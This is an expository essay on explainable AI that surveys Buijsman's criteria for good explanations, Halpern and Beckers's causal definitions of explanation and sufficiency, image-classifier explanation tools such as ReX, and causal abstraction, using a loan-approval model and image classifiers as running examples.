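The first is abstractness. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also applies to other shades of red. One variable is more abstract than another if its value follows from the other's actual value but not the other way round, as being red follows from being scarlet. An explanation of the banana photo's classification could cite a particular set of yellow pixels, the presence of a yellow shovel, or the fact that the picture is mostly yellow. The last is the most abstract and probably covers the most other pictures that the classifier would call bananas.

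A complete copy of the AI's input-output function would be a poor explanation because it lacks abstractness. We could use it to answer every question about this AI correctly, but the answers would be in terms of millions of pixel values.

An explanation can be too abstract. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when it gets food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain, and call all of these "stimulating". "Because it was presented with something stimulating" is more abstract than "because the card was red" and covers every case of pecking, yet it is a worse explanation. To exclude it, Buijsman adds a requirement of specificity, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Blanchard. An explanation should leave out alternatives that make no difference in the actual case. While the card is red, the pigeon pecks whether or not there is food, so food does not belong in the explanation.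 The shades of red are not separate alternatives in this sense, because a card that becomes crimson stops being scarlet. Specificity therefore doesn't require replacing "red" with "scarlet". If two explanations are equally specific, Buijsman prefers the more abstract one.

A drawback of specificity is that explanations of the adviser's AI can omit the shortcut. Suppose an approved customer has a high score and no box. The AI forecasts approval for any score above 0, with or without a box, so the most specific explanation mentions only the score. The adviser could read the explanations for every approved customer without a box and never learn about the shortcut. For a refused customer, the explanation has to mention the box, because the AI forecasts refusal only if both routes to approval fail. An adviser who wants to know when the AI will go wrong would therefore learn more from the refusals.

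Breadth is the range of cases to which an explanation applies. If Mary went bungee-jumping because of a gene, it is better to say that the gene makes people take risks than that it makes them go bungee-jumping. Buijsman extends this to explanations that cover more than one AI. The classifier that recognises the tench by the angler's fingers does so because the two almost always occurred together in its training data, which made using the fingers the easiest way to be accurate. The same explanation covers the safety deposit box and a recruitment system for engineering jobs that rejects women. It also shows what would happen if the training data were different, which no rule about a single trained model can do.

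Accuracy is the most familiar mark. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is worse than "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" if only the low-density kind does harm. For AI, Buijsman suggests measuring the average squared error of the generalisation:

error = Σ (G(b, X) − b(X))² / N

The sum runs over every algorithm b in a set B and every possible input X, and N is the number of pairs (b, X). If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the error is the share of pairs for which the rule is wrong.

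The result depends heavily on which inputs one includes. A rule that leaves out the box is never wrong about the adviser's AI on the bank's records, but on all possible inputs it is wrong about every customer who has a box and a low score.

The choice of algorithms matters just as much. Suppose B contains the adviser's AI and two others that lack the shortcut, and each rule must treat all three alike. For customers with a box and a low score, a rule that includes the box is wrong about two of the AIs, while a rule that omits it is wrong about one. The second rule therefore counts as more accurate, although the adviser needs the first. Buijsman agrees that the algorithms should be relevant to the one in question and suggests variants with different training data or algorithms of the same type, but he leaves the definition of relevance to later work. One can avoid the problem by specifying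 in the rule which AI it is about, but the rule then gets longer with each AI added.

Buijsman doesn't say how much accuracy to give up for breadth either, only that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one. Some sacrifice seems unavoidable, since *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) concludes that in a complex environment, an AI that performs well enough for practical use cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and readable by humans. Buijsman also sets aside how easily people can understand an explanation, because he considers this hard to define without experiments.

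### What the account predicts about users

Each of these claims implies something about the people who read the explanations, and Buijsman himself calls for tests. He suggests writing explanations by hand, so that researchers need not wait for software that can produce them. The least that better explanations should do is help people predict the AI's output. Researchers could then check whether people act on the output only when it is correct. In terms of the two running examples, the predictions are as follows:

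| What differs | Explanations to compare | Expected advantage of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or lone counterfactual | "Without a box, income + 5 × savings must be above 225,000" or "an income of 100,001 would have been enough" | Better predictions for customers with other savings |
| Abstractness | "The picture is mostly yellow" or a map of the yellow pixels | Better predictions of which new pictures the AI will call bananas |
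| Specificity | "She has a box" or "she meets one of the AI's criteria" | Better predictions of what happens if she gives up the box |
| Breadth | "AIs often adopt features that accompanied the right answer in training" or "this AI uses the box" | Quicker suspicion of shortcuts in a different AI |
| Accuracy | The full rule or the rule without the box | Fewer wrong predictions for customers with a box and a low score |

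The prediction about breadth can conflict with the others. An adviser who hears only that AIs often adopt such features does not know that this one uses the box, and will probably predict its output worse than a colleague who knows this. Buijsman's account favours broad explanations, but the broadest ones may help people only with AIs they haven't encountered yet.

A failed test should also be able to count against Buijsman's account of explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026) discusses studies in which feature importance scores and counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve users' reliance on an AI, and users became no better at predicting what it would do. Buijsman reasons that anyone who grasps an explanation should predict better, so these methods probably failed to make the systems less opaque, and the studies provide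 little evidence about the effects of real understanding.

This is a plausible reading of those studies, since his 2022 definition had already classed feature attributions as incomplete. But applying the same reasoning to every disappointing result would make the account impossible to refute, because one could always say that the users had not received a real explanation. Boge and Mosig argue that explanations of AI should be as testable as scientific ones. For Buijsman's account, that means using his definition to decide, before the experiment, which texts count as explanations and which are deeper.

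### Causes, functions and reasons

So far, the inputs of an AI have counted as causes of its output. Buijsman gives up that description in a later book chapter, *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function fitted to data, and that mathematical functions don't cause anything. The computer that runs the model does contain causal processes, but the same model can run on many computers, so it isn't identical to the events in any one of them.

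Buijsman still keeps most of the 2022 account. Woodward requires an intervention on X to cause X to change, disconnect X from whatever normally determines it, affect the outcome only through X, and be independent of the outcome's other causes. Buijsman finds that changes to a model's inputs can meet all four requirements once one removes the word "cause" from them. The output still depends on the input in that a different input could give a different output, and he thinks this is enough for an explanation. Structural equations can also describe such dependence, so the tools of causal inference remain usable.

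The difficulty is the direction of explanation. The applicant's income helps to explain the forecast, but the forecast doesn't explain the income. Mathematical dependence, however, can run both ways. Software for counterfactual explanations starts from the desired output, "granted", and calculates the nearest input that produces it, so there are true statements about what the input would have been if the output had been different. Buijsman replies that a program has an order of execution. It calculates the output from the income, and overwriting the output doesn't change the income. This reply indirectly reintroduces causation, since he admits that one can rely on the causal order in the computers that run the program.

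Some explanations cannot rely on an order of execution. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score cannot simultaneously satisfy three common definitions of fairness between two groups, except in special cases such as equal base rates. If a disease is more common in women than in men, for example, every test that estimates the risk will be skewed in at least one of three ways. Buijsman calls this an explanation by constraint. Knowing the constraint helps users, who may otherwise expect a better model to remove one skew without creating another.

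Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, keeps the causal reading. He asks whether counterfactual explanations reveal the causes of a model's output, rather than causes in the target system. He agrees with Buijsman that mathematical objects are not the right kind of thing to stand in causal relations, and Buijsman's chapter takes its theory of mathematical counterfactuals from a paper Baron co-wrote. They disagree about whether a trained model is a mathematical object or a working system.

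Baron applies Woodward's test for a cause, which holds all other variables fixed, and concludes that counterfactual explanations always contain some causal information. If changing one input reverses the output, that input is a cause. If several inputs have to change together, one can treat the group as a single variable, and each input is then part of a cause.

But the explanation may leave out some causes. The software usually reports only the smallest changes that reverse the output, and somebody has to define "small". Baron imagines a dishonest bank that always counts a change of race as larger than a change of income or savings. Race would then never appear in the counterfactuals, even if it had caused the refusal. Causes can also be left out without dishonesty. For the adviser's applicant, the smallest change in money is a rise in savings to just over 30,000, and software that reported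 only this change would leave out the box.

Baron therefore wants users to receive a list of all the causes, which would help them contest a decision, and a list of practical changes, which would help them get a better one next time. For the refused applicant, the list of causes would contain income, savings and the box, each as a separate cause.

Baron's procedure for listing causes needs a correction. In a model that ignores race, changing race and income together still reverses the output whenever changing income alone does, so the procedure would list race as "part of a cause". It should count a group of inputs only if changing every member is necessary to reverse the output. The procedure may also take too long. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible groups, each with many values to try, and Baron leaves open whether the calculation is feasible.

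Whether the AI is a mathematical function or a causal system makes little difference to the adviser, who tests it by changing the inputs either way. It matters when something breaks, because, as Buijsman notes, the function and the running program agree only as long as there are no bugs or hardware faults. If the input form drops a digit from the applicant's savings, for example, an explanation of the function does not help.

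The choice between causes and reasons has more practical importance. People often say that an AI refused someone "for the reason that" their savings were too low. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that describe an AI in terms of beliefs and aims, as long as they track its behaviour. He thinks they are often enough to judge whether a decision is justified. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also argues for AI that gives reasons.

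In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against both. A reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's point of view, which presupposes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. If reasons are instead inner states that cause behaviour, it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to the attitudes that reasons involve. Graff concludes that causal explanations suit AI better, and that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on AI too much.

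The shortcut shows how this could happen. "The AI regards a safety deposit box as a sign of wealth" sounds sensible and may reassure the adviser, while "The output changes to 'granted' if one ticks the box, whatever the savings" describes the same behaviour but invites suspicion. An experiment could easily test whether users respond differently to the two sentences.

Language models make the question more pressing, because they can write such explanations themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined whether models can edit a text so that their own decision about it changes. Larger models were better at this. When the prompt guided the models through a rationale, their edits became smaller and closer to what humans would point to, but changed the models' decisions less reliably.

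## Beckers and Halpern on explanations that guide action

Unlike Buijsman's definition of explanation, which doesn't mention the recipient, the older definition in *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) depends on what the recipient already knows. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. His years in asbestos manufacturing explain the illness to somebody who didn't know about them, but not to a friend who did. If the friend doesn't know that asbestos causes cancer, he still needs that part of the causal model as an explanation.

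The adviser is in the friend's position. She typed the applicant's income and savings into the form herself, so she already knows every input value, but not the rule that connects them to the forecast.

### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl represent a listener's knowledge as a set K, which contains every context that the listener considers possible. Halpern revised their definition in a 2016 book, and Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate the new version. The values X = x explain an outcome if they meet four conditions:

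1. In every context in K, setting X to x would bring about the outcome.
2. In every context in K where X = x and the outcome both occur, at least one of the values in X = x is an actual cause of the outcome, or part of one.
3. No smaller set of values meets the first two conditions.
4. X = x and the outcome occur together in at least one context in K.

The explanation is trivial if the listener, having seen the outcome, already knew that X = x. Condition 1 is new in the revised version, and Halpern and Pass call it the key part. Condition 1 makes an explanation useful for action, because anyone who brings about X = x can expect the outcome.

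Suppose two of the adviser's colleagues know how her AI works and hear that it forecast a refusal. One knows that the applicant earns 75,000 and has no safety deposit box. For her, the savings of 25,000 explain the forecast, because at that income they guarantee a refusal. The other knows about the savings and the lack of a box, so for him the income explains the forecast. For the adviser, who knows all three values, any explanation that merely lists them is trivial.

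Condition 2 needs a definition of actual cause. By the simplest test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, but this test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, yet most people call her throw the cause and not his. Halpern's definition lets us hold some other variables at their actual values while we change the candidate cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. We can't show the same for Billy's throw, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, which it didn't.

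Few explanations meet all the conditions exactly, so Halpern and Pearl also define partial ones. In one example, Victoria has a tan, and somebody mentions that she went on holiday to the Canary Islands. The holiday may not explain the tan, since it could have been cloudy there and she could have used a tanning salon. If the probability of sun was 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. An explanation with high goodness can still be uninformative. If somebody thinks there is a tiny chance that some other gas fed a forest fire, "there was oxygen" is a very good partial explanation for them. It has almost no explanatory power, though, because forests rarely burn even when oxygen is present.

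### Image classifiers

Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), apply the revised definition to AI. Every pixel is a variable, the label is another, and each context corresponds to a picture. Hardly any patch of pixels guarantees a label in every possible picture, so they use partial explanations with two probabilities. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "cat" and the candidate explanation is the patch that shows the cat's head:

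- β is the probability that a picture gets the label "cat" once somebody pastes the head onto it.
- α is the probability, among pictures that have this head and the label "cat", that some part of the head belongs to an actual cause of the label.

A photo's label can have several explanations. The ears and nose may be enough for the label, and so may the tail and hind paws. Mothilal and colleagues used a simplified version of Halpern's definition, which gives odd results in such cases. Chockler and Halpern show this with an election in which any one of three votes is enough for a candidate to win. Under Halpern's definition, each vote is an explanation by itself, but under the simplified version, only all three together are.

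The more interesting case for doctors is a scan that the AI labels "no tumour". Tumours are rare, so almost any single healthy-looking pixel would get a high α and β, but no radiologist would accept it as the reason. Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspected of having a tumour, and requiring values very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Another option is a grid of healthy pixels too closely spaced for the smallest tumour to fit between them. These are only proposals. Existing tools build an explanation from the pixels they rank as most important, which doesn't work when a tumour could be anywhere.

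For positive labels there is a working tool, ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) present in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. It needs only the classifier's outputs. Descriptions in *You Only Explain Once* (2023) and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) give the following steps:

1. Divide the picture into four parts.
2. Mask every combination of parts and run the classifier on each result.
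3. Give each part a degree of responsibility. A part that is enough for the original label by itself gets 1. If the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each of them gets 1/5.
4. Divide the most responsible parts further and repeat. By default the whole procedure runs 20 times.
5. Starting from a fully masked picture, reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

The result is approximate, because finding an exact minimal patch is computationally intractable. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, tested three classifiers on three sets of pictures. ReX's patches covered about 4% of the picture on average, while patches built from LIME's ranking covered about 14%.

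A small patch contains little irrelevant material, but it may not tell a person much. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a classifier identified a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. When given only the sufficient patch, it chose the same label with a confidence of 0.04. Patches that were both sufficient and necessary for the label, and reproduced the original confidence, took up about half the picture on average. Kelly and Chockler say they don't claim that causal explanations are easier to interpret than others.

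The masking is also a problem because almost every masked picture is unlike the training data, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* acknowledges. Janzing and colleagues could answer a similar objection to SHAP, because strange combinations of inputs do occur when a bank starts giving away boxes. That answer doesn't work for masked scans, because no doctor will ever be asked to read one that is 96% blank.

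Finally, the guarantee holds only if the rest of the picture stays hidden. In one photo, a single patch was enough for the label "ladybird" with everything else masked, but the label changed to "newt" when a few more pixels became visible. A user who sees just the patch can't tell how much the label depends on the masking.

### Guarantees with conditions attached

Beckers's 2022 paper is largely about stating such conditions. He returns to the bank example and imagines an applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000. Their savings are 15,000 + 25,000 = 40,000, which makes the score 50,000 + 200,000 − 225,000 = 25,000, so the bank will grant the loan. Somebody tells the applicant that this income and deposit are sufficient. The applicant concludes that they don't need such high savings and spends 20,000. The score drops to 50,000 + 100,000 − 225,000 = −75,000, and the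 bank refuses the loan.

The applicant would be right to be upset, although the statement was true in one sense. Beckers distinguishes three senses of "sufficient":

- X = x is weakly sufficient for an outcome if setting X to x produces the outcome in every context, provided that nobody intervenes on anything else.
- X = x is directly sufficient if it produces the outcome whatever values the other variables take, including values that somebody sets by intervention.
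- X = x is strongly sufficient along a set of variables N if N includes the outcome and X = x is directly sufficient for particular values of everything in N. The outcome then follows as long as nobody interferes with N, whatever happens to the remaining variables.

An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient for the loan but not directly sufficient. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient. The income and deposit are also strongly sufficient along the set containing savings and the loan, because they fix savings at 40,000, and the box makes no difference.

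Beckers defines a sufficient explanation as a pair consisting of the values that guarantee the outcome and the variables that must be left alone. The applicant should have heard "Your income and deposit guarantee the loan as long as you don't touch your savings." Beckers rejects the idea that explanations should always use direct sufficiency, even though nothing can undo it. In his terminology, an explanation is good if no other explanation of the same outcome needs only some of its values and protected variables.

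Leaving a variable alone differs from holding it fixed. Someone who holds savings at 40,000 is intervening on them, for instance by topping up the account after every withdrawal. Savings that are left alone still follow the savings equation, so they will rise if income rises. The difference matters most to applicants the bank has already refused.

### Advice after a refusal

Research on algorithmic recourse is about what people can do to reverse an unfavourable decision. Beckers takes the example of the loan applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 from this literature and uses it to distinguish three readings of "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher".

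On the direct reading, income changes and everything else stays at its actual value, which gives the familiar figure of just over 100,000. This is how developers of counterfactual explanations for AI usually understand them. On the standard reading in the causation literature, savings rise with income, which gives just over 85,000. (Beckers's own figures are 100,000 and 85,000, but both give a score of exactly 0, and his loan equation requires a score above 0.)

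The third reading lets the speaker choose a "witness", a set of variables to hold at their actual values while the others respond. The direct reading is the special case where the witness includes every other input, and the standard reading is the one where it includes none.

The lower figure is more attractive but easier to misuse. Suppose the applicant gets a job that pays 86,000. Savings rise to 28,300 and the score to 2,500, which is enough. If the applicant then spends 1,000 of the savings, the score falls by 5,000 and the bank refuses again. Beckers therefore combines the witness with protected variables. His version of a counterfactual explanation consists of two sufficient explanations, one for what happened and one for the alternative, with the same witness and protected variables. For this applicant it would read: "The bank refused because your income was 75,000 rather than 85,001,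 given your initial deposit of 2,500 and provided that your savings go on depending on your income as before."

The better figure to recommend depends on the applicant's plans. The savings equation describes how much customers normally save, but an applicant can decide to do something else. Someone who intends to spend the whole pay rise should aim for 100,001. The longer explanation lets applicants work this out for themselves, though nobody has shown that they would. It is also a lot to read, and applicants could easily overlook the part about savings.

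### Actual causes

A short counterfactual explanation is not always available. Suppose a rich applicant has an income of 250,000, an initial deposit of 50,000 and therefore savings of 125,000. The bank grants the loan, and no change in income alone would have reversed that decision, because the savings are more than enough. The applicant may still want to know whether income matters, for instance because they plan to spend all their savings and change jobs.

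Beckers answers this with a definition of actual cause that lies between his two kinds of explanation. The value x, rather than x′, is an actual cause of an outcome if x is part of a good sufficient explanation of the outcome and replacing x with x′ would not give an explanation that is at least as good. The new explanation is at least as good if it needs no additional values or protected variables.

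An income of 250,000 guarantees the loan even with no savings, but an income of 200,000 doesn't. So an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of the approval, and the applicant should not take a job at 200,000 and empty the account. An income of 230,000 would also guarantee the loan without savings, so an income of 250,000 rather than 230,000 is not an actual cause, and the applicant could take a job at 230,000, empty the account and still get the loan.

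The second part of the definition excludes some absurd advice. A short circuit starts a fire in an office building, the flames set off the sprinklers, and the sprinklers put out the fire before the building burns down. There are two equations:

- sprinklers = on if there is a fire, and off otherwise
- building burns down = yes if there is a fire and the sprinklers are off, and no otherwise

In this model, the fire is a good sufficient explanation of the building's survival, provided that nobody interferes with the sprinklers. But starting a fire is not a sensible way to protect a building. "No fire" would also guarantee that the building survives, even if the sprinklers were broken. Because "no fire" is the better explanation, the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival.

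Beckers proves that every counterfactual explanation in his sense contains an actual cause, while the case of the rich applicant shows that the reverse is false. He also applies his definition of actual cause to fairness. Suppose one recruiter rejects all religious candidates, another rejects all non-religious ones, and a candidate needs the approval of both. A religious candidate would still have been rejected if they had not been religious, so on the standard reading the rejection doesn't depend on religion, and a fairness test based on that reading detects no problem. On Beckers's definition, religion was an actual cause of the rejection, through the first recruiter's decision. This case doesn't favor his definition over Halpern's, which gives the same answer if one holds the second recruiter's actual decision fixed.

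Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what an actual cause is. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that a universal mathematical definition has been hard to find and that some authors prefer to accept several. Halpern and Pass discuss a man who runs away from a bomb he could have defused with a 100-digit code. On Halpern's definition, running away caused the explosion because some code would have prevented it. This holds even if the man had no idea which code to enter, so identifying the cause would hardly guide his actions.

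Beckers has continued to revise his own view, and in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) offers a new definition that also covers models whose equations don't fix a single result. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) examines seven definitions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who had sorted them into rival types. He proves that their latest definition is equivalent to one definition from each of the other two types, and one of its conditions is strong sufficiency under another name. So the idea of naming the variables to leave alone has been more stable than any particular definition of actual cause. An experiment with users could test sufficient and counterfactual explanations before the dispute over definitions is settled.

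### When the inputs do not affect each other

All these distinctions depend on income affecting savings. Beckers proves that if no input affects any other, the three kinds of sufficiency are equivalent, and so are the three readings of a counterfactual. His actual causes then coincide with the parts of good sufficient explanations.

Suppose savings had nothing to do with income. An income is weakly sufficient for the loan if it secures the loan in every context. The contexts would now include every possible amount of savings at that income, so the income would have to secure the loan whatever the savings are, which is what direct sufficiency requires. With counterfactuals, changing income would leave savings unchanged, so holding savings fixed would make no difference. The figure of 85,000 would no longer appear, leaving only 100,000.

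Many tools for recourse and counterfactual explanation assume that inputs are independent in this way, because their developers have no causal model. Beckers considers this assumption obviously false in most cases. An applicant can't learn from such a tool that a pay rise also increases savings, or that they should leave the savings alone.

The assumption is true of the AI's input form, however. If the adviser types in a higher income, the number in the savings field stays the same. A plain counterfactual or a rule is therefore enough to explain how the AI's output depends on its inputs, without any of these distinctions. This fits with Beckers's concession that feature attribution is appropriate for questions about the AI itself. He concedes too much to attribution, given how poorly SHAP predicted the effects of changing an input in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, but he is right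 that such questions don't require a causal model of the bank.

The same distinction helps with a disagreement about images. According to *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), applications such as ReX use causal models of depth two, in which the inputs determine the output directly. Chockler and Halpern adopt this structure for convenience but say that it is generally untrue, because one expects an eye below a cat's ear. Chockler and colleagues argue that it is accurate, because covering the ear in a photo doesn't change the pixels that show the eye. This second claim is about image files rather than cats, and it is the relevant one for explaining a classifier, though Chockler and colleagues mention a possible exception for models designed to learn causes and not just correlations.

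### Where the causal model would come from

For advice about the world, somebody has to supply a causal model of the target system. Beckers assumes that this model is perfect and also requires it to be consistent with the AI, meaning that the two agree about every case that can be observed. The adviser's AI is consistent with the model of the bank on the bank's records, despite its shortcut. An explanation drawn from that model would be correct about loans but would leave out the shortcut.

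Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, say that causal models are "almost never identifiable from data". They cite a theorem that several models can fit the same observations perfectly and still disagree about interventions and counterfactuals. Suppose the bank's records showed only that people with higher incomes have larger savings. Income might increase savings, or savings might increase income, because people with money in the bank can afford to train for better jobs. In the second case, a pay rise wouldn't add to the applicant's savings, and the income needed would be just above 100,000 instead of 85,000.

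Data on more variables can help to determine the direction of causation. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (Buijsman, 2023) describes two families of methods for doing this. One family starts by connecting every variable to every other, then deletes the connections between variables that turn out to be independent, if necessary after other variables are taken into account. It can then give a direction to some of the remaining connections. For example, if initial deposits and income are each related to savings but not to each other, both connections must point towards savings. That would settle the applicant's case. But people with higher incomes seem likely to make larger deposits too, and if they do, we can't draw this inference. The method also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones, and no test of conditional independence is valid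 in all circumstances.

The second family scores whole graphs by how well they fit the data and always returns a complete answer, which may be wrong. Buijsman reports results for one such method, which uses neural networks to generate and compare data. In 100 runs on the same dataset, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It included the same false arrow in 95 runs, so an adviser who saw that consistency would have good reason to trust the arrow.

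Estimating the strength of each effect is easier once somebody has supplied the graph. In a technique called double machine learning, one model predicts the supposed cause from the other variables and a second predicts the outcome from them. The analyst then checks how strongly the unexplained part of the cause predicts the unexplained part of the outcome. Buijsman cites a study of oil spills in which researchers began with a causal graph and used this technique to find that chemical dispersants slowed the breakdown of oil in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water. This result, though useful, depends on the graph they started with.

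A partial model may be enough for some purposes. Beckers points to work that combines incomplete causal knowledge with machine learning, including a probabilistic approach to recourse by Karimi and colleagues. If the equations are uncertain, the refused applicant should be told something like "90,000 will probably be enough", which resembles the partial explanations of Halpern and Pearl. Lee and colleagues explain single events without trying to recover the whole model. They compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if some of the variables had taken values typical of the population, and they divide the difference among the variables with Shapley's formula. The result respects causal structure, but it is again one number per variable.

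Predictive AIs are often very accurate, so extracting the causal model from one of them is an appealing idea. Researchers can already summarise parts of a neural network's behaviour in a few structural equations. Buijsman mentions that equations with at most two intermediate variables matched the language model Alpaca's answers on a simple pricing task 85% of the time. He suggests that scientists could treat equations extracted from an AI as candidate explanations of the phenomenon it predicts.

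He also explains why they would often be wrong. One AI that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die gave those with asthma a lower risk than others. This was accurate for the hospital records, because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Equations extracted from the AI would correctly show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. But a doctor who read them as a model of the patients would conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, and might send patients with asthma home. Adding the level of care to the AI's inputs could reduce the error, but Buijsman doubts that it would remove it, because a predictive model doesn't account for how its inputs affect each other. He thinks people need to test such equations by intervening in the world before relying on them.

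## Simplifying a network into a causal model people can read

A neural network comes with a complete causal model, because its code specifies every operation. Beckers and Halpern remark that the difficulty in explaining AI is often that the only available causal model is too complicated for people to understand. A smaller model would be easier to read, but somebody has to check that it still describes the network accurately.

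### When a simple model is faithful

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the problem with a vote. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign in favour can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each advertisement, each person's vote and the number of votes in favour. The context determines how each person would respond to each combination of advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group, such as young singles or older, wealthier voters, tend to respond alike. The simple model keeps the advertisements but replaces the 99 votes with three group totals and the overall count with a variable for which side won.

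Suppose the campaign airs only the first advertisement, and 20 people in the first group, 12 in the second and 25 in the third then vote in favour. That makes 57 votes, so the proposition passes. One can get this result by running the detailed model with all 99 voters and then adding up each group. One can also air the advertisement in the simple model and let its equations produce the totals. If the simple model is faithful, both routes lead to 20, 12, 25 and a win, and they agree for every other combination of advertisements and every other context. In symbols:

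τ(L(u, i)) = H(σ(u), ω(i))

- L is the detailed (low-level) model and H is the simple (high-level) one.
- L(u, i) is the state of all the variables in L after the intervention i in the context u.
- τ translates states of L into states of H, here by adding up votes. σ does the same for contexts and ω for interventions.

In words, intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening.

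Some groupings fail this test. If one voter were a celebrity whose vote swayed the other groups, two situations with the same totals could have different winners. Even a good grouping makes some questions unanswerable. Bribing all 33 members of a group corresponds to setting that group's total, but bribing a single voter doesn't correspond to anything in the simple model, because the group's total could still be any number from 1 to 33.

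The equation leaves people free to choose the contexts, the interventions and the translations, and careless choices allow bad simplifications to satisfy it. Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom step by step.

They begin with the exact transformation, defined by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017). This definition applies to models that assign probabilities to contexts, and it requires only that both routes give the same probabilities for the states of the simple model. The simple model can therefore be arbitrary about anything with probability 0. For example, suppose the refused applicant from the earlier sections is certain to be the next customer, and no interventions are allowed. A model in which the bank refuses everyone then counts as an exact transformation of the bank.

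A uniform transformation has to work whatever the probabilities are, which means the equation must hold in every context. This excludes the model that refuses everyone. But people can still choose which interventions correspond. Suppose income and savings can each be high or low. In model A, savings are high exactly when income is high, and in model B the two are unrelated. In A, allow only interventions on income, and in B, only interventions that set both variables to the same level. If "set income to high" in A corresponds to "set both to high" in B, the results always agree. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although raising income increases savings only in A.

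Another flaw is that the supposedly simple model can contain more than the detailed one. It could have an extra switch that is on in every translated state but makes all the other variables behave erratically when off.

Beckers and Halpern's definition of an abstraction repairs both flaws. The translation of states now determines the translation of interventions. If the translation leaves income and savings unchanged, setting income alone in A must correspond to setting income alone in B, and the equation fails. Every state of the simple model must also correspond to some state of the detailed one, which rules out the extra switch.

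An abstraction may still cover only some of the interventions that its variables suggest. For example, a simple model of a picture with 100 × 100 black or white pixels might have two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the picture, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too. The two counts therefore cannot be set independently. A strong abstraction excludes such cases because it has to cover every intervention on the simple model. This matters for explanations because people who read about two variables will naturally ask what happens if only one changes, and only a strong abstraction guarantees an answer.

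Finally, in a constructive abstraction each variable of the simple model summarises a group of detailed variables, and the groups don't overlap. The simple model may leave out some detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern expect this type to be the most useful in practice, and they conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive apart from minor technicalities. The grouping also lets us identify which part of the detailed model represents which variable of the simple one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that under the weaker definitions, two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without our knowing this.

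Theorists have since proposed many variants. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many of the existing notions are special cases of a single definition.

### Explanations that are only roughly true

Simple models of real systems are rarely exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. Researchers derived a simple climate model from detailed maps of wind and sea temperature. One of the model's states matched what people normally call El Niño, but the model's predictions were only approximately right.

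To measure how far a simple model is off, Beckers and colleagues compare the results of the two routes:

error = the largest value, over all contexts u and allowed interventions i, of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(σ(u), ω(i)))

Here d measures the distance between two states of the simple model, and σ is the translation of contexts that makes the error smallest. An error of 0 means the abstraction is exact.

Suppose the adviser reads that her AI forecasts approval whenever income + 5 × savings is above 225,000, with no mention of the safety deposit box. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, this rule has an error of 0 on the bank's records. But if somebody changes the refused applicant's record to show a safety deposit box, the AI's output changes to 1 while the rule still gives 0. The error is then 1, the highest possible, even if hardly any customer has both a box and a low score.

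A worst case can be too strict a standard, so Beckers and colleagues also define versions for models with probabilities. One version averages the error over contexts but still uses the worst intervention. If 30% of customers have a score of 0 or less, ticking the box for everyone makes the rule wrong about 30% of them, so the error is 0.3. Buijsman's average error can be close to 0 in the same case if few inputs combine a ticked box with a low score. The error under the worst intervention is more informative for an adviser who expects the bank to start giving away boxes.

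Another version measures how often the error reaches some threshold. A doctor might accept an explanation that is usually off by one percentage point on a patient's risk, but not one that is sometimes off by 20 points.

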